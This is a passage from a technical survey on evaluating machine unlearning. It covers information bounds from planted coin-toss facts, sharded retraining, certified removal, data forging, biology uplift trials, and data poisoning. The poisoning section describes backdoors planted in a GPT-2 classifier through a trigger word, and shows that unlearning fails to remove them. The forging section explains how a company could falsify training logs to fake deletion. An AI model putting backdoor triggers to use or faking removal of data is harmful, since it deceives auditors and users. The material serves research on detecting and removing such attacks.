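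In a hypothetical test, a tester invents 400 people before training and tosses a coin for each. The training text gives the person's birth year as 1965 for heads and 1966 for tails. After training, an engineer applies an unlearning method to all 400 facts. The tester then uses a *decoder*, any procedure that turns the model's weights into a guess at each person's birth year. The decoder may query the model, probe its hidden states or retrain it on other planted facts, but it must not have access to the answers under test.

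Let $Y$ be the year for one person, $W$ the weights after unlearning and $\hat{Y}$ the decoder's guess, which is right with probability $p$. The coin makes $Y$ uncertain by exactly 1 bit. The guess comes from the weights, so it can't reveal more about $Y$ than they do. For anyone who has the guess, the only open question is whether it is right, and the uncertainty about that is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

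The uncertainty about $Y$ given the weights is therefore at most $H(p)$, and the information they still hold is

$$I(W;Y) = 1 - H(Y \mid W) \ge 1 - H(p).$$

Under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, the weights must hold zero information about the facts. Since the coin tosses are independent, the lower bounds for the individual facts add up. At 75% accuracy, the weights hold at least 75 bits about the 400 people.

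| Correct out of 400 | Accuracy | Minimum bits per fact if $p$ equals the accuracy | Minimum after allowing for sampling error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 53% | 0.003 | 0 |
| 240 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 360 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.46 |

With 400 facts, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is 2.5 points, so a score of 53% could easily be luck. Someone with no information would score at least that high, with 212 or more correct answers, about one time in eight. That chance falls below 5% at 217 correct answers, or just over 54%.

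Coin tosses decided the correct answers, so if the weights contain nothing about those answers, the number of correct guesses follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 400 coin tosses, whatever the decoder does. Always guessing 1965 doesn't improve a decoder's expected score, and neither does learning the typical patterns of invented biographies, although such patterns did help on *TOFU*.

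For planted facts, influence and information also coincide, because a coin-tossed birth year appears only in the planted text.

### Why chance accuracy doesn't prove absence

The formula gives a lower bound because the decoder may miss information that the weights contain. Suppose an unlearning method scrambled each year with a secret random key and stored both the scrambled year and the key in the weights. Most decoders would get 50% accuracy, which gives a bound of 0 bits, even though the weights would still determine every answer.

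Results on real models also depend heavily on the decoder. The *Hubble* models were trained on chats between invented people with random usernames. They did little better than guessing when given a username and asked to pick the right person's description from ten. When given the description and asked for the username, the largest model trained on the smaller corpus was right 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times in its training data.

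Deeb and Roger's deliberately hidden birthdays allow a calculation in bits. Their questions had four options, and with $k$ equally likely options the bound becomes

$$I(W;Y) \ge \log_2 k - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2(k-1).$$

The model answered 35% of direct questions correctly, which implies that it retained at least 0.04 of the 2 bits needed to identify an answer. After retraining on other birthdays, its accuracy was 83%, which implies at least 1.07 bits. Direct questioning had therefore missed nearly all the information that retraining revealed.

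A tester who tries many decoders and reports the best result can overestimate the remaining information. The Llama model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% in its best run. The formula converts that score to about 0.01 bits, although the true amount is zero. The tester should choose the decoder's settings on one group of planted facts and run the final test once on another.

A convincing negative result needs a decoder that works on both the original model and a model in which someone has deliberately hidden the planted facts. Even then, it shows only that this decoder found nothing. The facts also have to be in the data before training, so the method can't assess existing models. Isolated birth years may be easier to remove than biology that connects to thousands of other things the model has learned. The engineer should not know which items in the forget set are planted, since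 an unlearning method could then treat them more thoroughly than the rest.

### Exact deletion by retraining a part

Some deletion guarantees come from how a model was trained and require no measurement of the result. The best-known method is *SISA* (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. A company divides its data into *shards*, trains one network on each and combines their predictions. To delete a record, it retrains only the network whose shard contained that record. The new combination has the same distribution as one trained without the record, so the deletion is exact. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes speed-ups of about tenfold over full retraining.

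The saving shrinks when many people ask for deletion at once. With $K$ equal shards and $m$ randomly located records, the expected share of the work to redo is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^m.$$

With 20 shards, handling one request takes 5% of the computation of full retraining, 20 requests take 64% and 100 requests take 99%. The company can process requests in batches, but people then wait longer for their data to be deleted.

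The guarantee assumes that the record influenced only the network trained on its shard. It fails if another shard contains a copy, or if all the networks started from a pretrained model whose training data included the record. The method has serious limitations for language models because a quotation from a popular book may occur in every shard, each network would learn from only a fraction of the text, and the company would have to run all the networks to produce each token. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the influence of that record, and the model may still learn the same fact from others.

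### Certified removal

*Certified removal* updates the existing weights and proves that the result is statistically close to retraining. The idea is easiest to see with a model that has a single weight $\theta$ and learns the average of $n$ numbers by minimising its squared distance from them. To remove the number $x$, one applies a *Newton step*, which uses the slope and curvature of the remaining loss to jump to its minimum:

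$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\theta - x}{n-1}.$$

For the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the weight is 6. Removing 10 without retraining gives $6 + (6-10)/4 = 5$, which is exactly the average of the other four.

The step is exact because the curvature of this loss is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the curvature varies, so the step is slightly inaccurate. The unlearning method then bounds the error and relies on random noise, added during training, to hide an error of that size. The amount of noise determines the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in the guarantee.

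This certification method works only if the loss has a single minimum and a known limit on how fast its curvature changes. A deep network's loss has many minima, so retraining could end at different ones. According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, the original method applied only to linear and logistic regression, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still calls such certificates impractical for language models. A company could certify a linear layer on top of a fixed network, provided the network was never trained on the record.

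### The same weights from different data

A guarantee about a procedure helps an outsider only if the company followed the procedure. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that neither the finished weights nor a record of the training run can prove deletion, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

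Training usually proceeds in small batches, and each step depends only on the average gradient over the batch. In the model that learns an average, a batch of 2 and 8 pulls the weight towards 5 by exactly the same amount as a batch of 4 and 6. If someone asks the company to delete the 8, it can leave the weights alone and edit its log to say that the step used 4 and 6. Anyone who recomputes the step will get the recorded result. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

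With real networks, the replacement batch needs to match only approximately, because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware and an auditor has to tolerate small errors. The company is also well placed to cheat, since it has every intermediate version of the model and needs to replace only the steps that used the deleted record.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning should not be defined by comparing an unlearned model's weights with those of a retrained model. They argue that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm, and that a company can at most show that it ran a suitable one. They apply this to certified removal as well, since someone still has to check that the company used the certified algorithm.

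The argument is convincing against proofs based on one set of weights or one log. It is weaker against the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, which compares the distribution of models from an unlearning procedure with the distribution from ordinary retraining. Ordinary retraining picks its batches at random and would almost never pick the sequence a forger had searched for. Thudi and colleagues reply that one could choose batches to make the distributions match, but this changes the training procedure that the definition holds fixed.

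Forging also doesn't invalidate evidence that information remains in the weights, although the weights can't prove that a record is gone. If a decoder gets 300 of 400 answers chosen by coin toss right, the probability of doing so by luck is far below one in a billion billion. A company could claim that the weights came from other data, but data selected to reproduce the planted text's effect would also have to carry information about the answers.

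Later work disputes how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing attacks can't make the gradients similar enough and that an auditor can easily detect them. This is plausible because it is easy to find a batch that matches the gradient for one weight, but a forgery has to match it for every weight in the network. The finding covers only known attacks and doesn't rule out better ones.

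Another response is to have the company prove what it computed. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider check a computation without seeing the private data in it, and adds defences against two published forging attacks. Such a proof shows that the company carried out the stated steps, but not that those steps remove anything. The company could also still keep a copy of the old model.

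### Whether retraining is affordable

The usual objection to reference models is that nobody can retrain a large model for every deletion request. Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With the same efficiency, retraining it on filtered data would take roughly 500,000 H100 hours, more than 30 times what a *Deep Ignorance* model took, and today's leading models are far larger than Llama 3 8B.

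This rules out retraining as a routine check, but researchers can also use a reference model to test methods and metrics. One pair of models is enough for many experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues and the *Hubble* team have both released theirs. When retraining isn't feasible, Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use the strongest reasonable substitute and to state that it is a substitute. Smaller filtered models from the same family, trained at several sizes to show the trend, would be better than no substitute.

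A company that can afford to train a filtered model may not need unlearning for the filtered subject, because it can release that model instead. This is a good argument for filtering out known dangerous subjects before training starts. Filtering doesn't help with requests that arrive afterwards, but developers can still use the filtered model to test which unlearning methods to trust for those requests.

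The compute needed to train reference models also limits how good a standard they provide. The NeurIPS competition could train 512 of them, but pretraining experiments usually have only one per setting. With a single reference, researchers can't measure how much reference models differ because of the random seed alone, so a small difference between an unlearned model and its reference is hard to interpret.

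### Whether a retrained model is the right standard

A model retrained without the forget set can still learn an unwanted ability from the remaining data, so Triantafillou and colleagues would leave out every example of the behaviour. A filtered model is a practical attempt at this, but it is hard to know whether the attempt succeeded. The model scored 35.4% on the shortcut-free WMDP questions, and the points above guessing could come from documents that the filter missed, from general biology knowledge or from shortcuts that nobody has found.

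Yoon and colleagues would answer that retraining without the listed data is still the right standard for deletion requests, and that preventing a model from giving dangerous help is a separate task. This seems right. If a novelist demands the deletion of a book, the fair comparison is a model trained without that book, even if that model can still summarise the plot from reviews. If the aim is to keep a model from helping with a weapon, it doesn't need to match a model trained on any particular dataset. The model trained with gradient ascent during pretraining matches its filtered reference poorly, but it may still be the safer of the two to release.

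The table pairs the common proxies with the closest direct measurement or guarantee.

| Proxy | Direct replacement | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the deleted material | The same questions for a model pretrained on filtered data | About 15,600 H100 hours at 6.9 billion parameters | The filter makes mistakes, and there is usually only one model per setting |
| Membership inference with a separate holdout set | Membership inference on texts that chance inserted or left out | Planning before pretraining, with less than 0.1% extra text | Results may not hold for unusual records |
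| Speed of relearning | The same training for the unlearned model and a filtered one | The filtered model, plus fine-tuning of both | Slow relearning can mean that something hinders learning |
| Recovery by retraining, prompts or probes | Coin-tossed facts, with these techniques as decoders | A few hundred planted facts and a search for a good decoder | It gives only a lower bound, and real knowledge is less isolated |
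| Closeness to a retrained model's outputs or weights | Certified removal | Noise during training | No practical certificate exists for whole language models |
| A company's training log | Sharded retraining with a proof of the computation | Running many networks, retraining the affected ones and producing the proof | Copies in other shards and facts learned from other records remain |

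## Tests of the harm that unlearning is meant to prevent

When the aim of unlearning is safety, the important measure is how much the unlearned model adds to what people can do without it, which researchers call *uplift*. Even a complete account of what the model's weights contain would not show uplift, because a novice may fail to get dangerous knowledge out of a model that has it, and deleting facts from a model makes little difference if anyone can find them with a web search.

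### From multiple-choice answers to an attack

A score on WMDP, a proxy by its own name, says something about harm only if several further steps hold:

1. The model picks the right options.
2. It also gives the right answers in its own words.
3. Its advice stays accurate through a long task with many follow-up questions.
4. Someone without expertise can get that advice out of the model and notice when it is wrong.
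5. That person can do the physical work.
6. The person can also obtain materials, avoid detection and carry out everything else an attack requires.

Most unlearning research stops at the first two steps. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in both formats for nine unlearning methods. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and preserved other abilities better than the other methods. But when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn for its heart risks, the RMU model made up a description, while a model unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. As in the earlier tests on facts about famous people, a method that trains models to refuse left multiple-choice accuracy high.

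Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as an extra answer option. Models unlearned with gradient ascent chose it often when it was always in the same position, but only about as often as chance when the researchers shuffled the options. These models had learned to pick a particular position, which lowers a WMDP score but doesn't indicate ignorance.

An invented answer is useless to an attacker but could injure a patient who asks about a painkiller, so honesty and safety can conflict. The later steps require people, and benchmark results can't replace them. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses "uplift" for changes in benchmark scores, including correct answers to WMDP biology questions, but cautions that claims about human capability need other evidence.

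### What people achieved with and without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow, and the main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

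In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Forty-seven worked either with AI or without it throughout, and the other ten alternated between the two.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
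| Laboratory trial: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory trial: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Computer trial: average accuracy | over 17% | about 5% |
| Computer trial: virology troubleshooting questions | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer trial: long design problem, key paper supplied | 53.4% | 58.2% |

The laboratory result is too imprecise to show that AI was useless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, and the 95% confidence interval puts the AI group's success rate anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

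Some of the failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a task that began with choosing materials and a method on the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the AI group as choosing correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had used a workable combination in their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, not 21%. Nobody can tell how the others would have done with the right materials, but the finding weakens the explanation that novices failed only because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

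*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, takes the two trials together as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, though the trials used different people, tasks and scoring. The review also repeats the computer trial's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about three and a half times.

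The exception in the computer trial was the long design problem, where AI access brought no measurable benefit. Everyone working on that problem had received the scientific paper containing the key method. The result fits the idea that removing knowledge from a model matters less when people already have a good source, but it is uncertain because the instructions contained errors and the models refused some requests.

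A model's own score was also a poor guide to what people achieved with it. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. If people can draw on only part of what a model knows, unlearning that lowers the model's score could reduce their success by much less, or it could remove the very part they were able to use.

### What a trial of unlearning would need

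None of these trials compared an unlearned model with its original, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one that did. The design itself is feasible. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people planned a laboratory procedure with one model and ten with another, although the study was too small for a statistically significant result. A trial of unlearning could give one group the original model, another the unlearned model and a third only the internet. If $s$ is each group's success rate, the share of the uplift that unlearning removed is

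$$\frac{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{unlearned}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{internet}}}.$$

With rates of 17%, 8% and 5%, unlearning would have removed three quarters of the uplift. On the core tasks in the laboratory trial, however, the denominator, which is the original model's uplift, would have been negative. A trial can't show that unlearning reduces uplift if the original model provides none.

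*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model before and after a safety measure. In this study at Amazon, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The increase in quality with AI exceeded the study's threshold only for radiological plans. Amazon then trained the model on adversarial examples and updated its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a follow-up test.

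This shows that a company can retest people after a change, but it provides little evidence about unlearning because the training and the filter changed together, and Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the retest. Their threshold also requires a statistically significant improvement in both plans written from scratch and revised plans. A result below the threshold could mean that the uplift had gone or that the test was too small to detect it.

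Sample size is a serious obstacle for rare successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. If the original model gave a success rate of 5.2% and unlearning halved it, that would be about 870 people per group. For growing cells, where AI may have raised success from 55.3% to 68.8%, about 200 per group would be enough to detect the complete loss of that gain. A difference between 17% and 5% on computer tasks would take only about 100 per group with one task each, so a first trial of unlearning would be most practical there.

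The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose researcher helped run it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place, so adding an unlearned model to a planned trial would cost much less than starting a new trial.

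The results would still apply only to certain people and models. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and all came from the Boston area. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Novices wouldn't normally retrain a model to recover deleted knowledge, but one skilled person could do so and share the retrained model. A trial of a model with public weights should therefore include a version that experts have already tried to restore. Models pretrained on filtered data would be another useful comparison.

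METR proposes trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict what people can do with a model's help. This is sensible for a model that a company controls, because the company can strengthen the safeguards if a trial finds a problem. METR acknowledges that the proposal doesn't work when a company can't reverse a release. Published weights can't be recalled, so a model released that way would need a trial beforehand.

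Even after a large, well-run trial, estimating how the measured uplift affects the risk of real harm would require judgement, because no experiment can check that relationship. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

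### Poisoned training data

Some harms are behaviours of the model itself, so a tester can count them without recruiting human participants. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model misbehave. If unlearning removes the influence of those examples, the misbehaviour should fall to the level of a model retrained without them.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on four kinds of poisoning. The models were ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the original training compute.

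- **Targeted poisoning** makes an image classifier mislabel particular pictures. The tester counts how many it still gets wrong in the way the attacker intended.
- **A backdoor** links a trigger word, such as "Disney", to an answer. The tester counts how often reviews containing the word produce the attacker's answer.
- **Indiscriminate poisoning** lowers accuracy on all new pictures.
- **Gaussian poisoning** adds random noise to training examples. It does no noticeable harm but leaves a trace that the tester can measure.

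No method removed all the effects of the poisoning, but some came close in one setting. The table shows accuracy on new pictures when 1,250 of the 50,000 training pictures had indiscriminate poisoning and each method had used its full allowance.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poisoned pictures | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
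| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |

Simply training further on the clean pictures repaired 87% of the damage, and SCRUB repaired 74%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning, which is too harsh given these figures. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance level.

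A method that works against one attack may fail against another. Further training on clean pictures usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poisoning. Gradient ascent reduced both in the image classifier, but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. Adding noise during further training reduced Gaussian poisoning in GPT-2, but not the backdoor. The paper's title is therefore accurate if "remove" means matching a retrained model in every test, but it does not reflect several partial successes.

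One proposed explanation is that training on poisoned examples moves the weights in directions that training on clean examples never does. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every clean example. If the poison changes $w_2$, further training on clean data can't change it back, because $w_2$ has no effect on the loss for those examples. Experiments with simple linear models supported this explanation, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not establish it for whole networks.

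Gaussian poisoning measures influence instead of harm, and it does so without a reference model. The tester records the noise $\xi$ added to each picture. After unlearning, the tester computes $g$, the direction in which a small change to the clean picture would raise the model's loss fastest, and then

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the weights hold no trace of $\xi$, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Chance fixes this baseline, as it does for birth years decided by coin toss.

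Suppose the average score for 750 poisoned pictures is 0.4. A rule with a 1% false positive rate would identify only 2.7% of them, so the trace is hard to see in any one picture. But the average has a standard error of 0.037, so it is 11 standard errors above zero, which would be overwhelming evidence that some influence remains. In the actual experiments, most methods looked successful under a standard membership inference attack, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the influence of the poisoned examples.

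These tests measure the harm directly, but their results still depend on the configuration. *MUBox* (2025) also found large differences between attacks on ResNet-18, and one method that preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled pictures did not when removing 5,000. Both models in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues are tiny by current standards. A company that discovers an attack may also not know the trigger, so it can't measure how often the behaviour occurs, and may not know all the poisoned examples, so it can't give an unlearning method the complete list.

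### Abilities learned from deleted data

Yoon and colleagues treat a backdoor as one kind of *derived capability*, a behaviour that a model learned from the deleted data and that extends beyond the examples in it. Other kinds include habits of style and tool use, and the mathematical skill that a model might gain from being trained on another firm's reasoning without permission. To test for such a skill, Yoon and colleagues propose *held-out tasks*, new problems that require the same ability. They don't report an experiment, but invented results show how one could work.

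| Model | Deleted questions | New mathematics problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Reference, trained without the reasoning | 50% | 55% | 80% |
| Unlearned by training refusals | 0% | 69% | 80% |
| Unlearned by damaging the model | 0% | 40% | 52% |
| Successfully unlearned | 51% | 56% | 79% |

Testing on the deleted questions makes the two failed models look the most successful. On new problems, the refusing model has kept 14 of the 15 percentage points that the unauthorised reasoning added. The damaged model has lost more than those 15 points, and its poor reading comprehension shows that the loss isn't specific to mathematics.

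The test needs a clear gap in accuracy between the original and reference models. With 1,000 new problems, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 15-point gap is easy to measure but a 2-point gap isn't. If there is no gap, the unauthorised data added nothing measurable to this ability. The unlearned model should then keep the ability, and a low score would be a sign of damage.

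The company may be able to afford a reference model if it used the unauthorised data only in a late stage of fine-tuning. It could repeat that stage without the data, and Yoon and colleagues accept this as a substitute for complete retraining. As with filtered pretraining, the company might prefer to release the retrained model instead of unlearning the data.

Choosing which held-out tasks to include is also hard. Training on worked solutions in mathematics might also improve programming or planning, which a test made up only of mathematics problems would miss. The company could first compare the original and reference models on a wide range of tasks, then test the unlearned model on the tasks where those two clearly differ.
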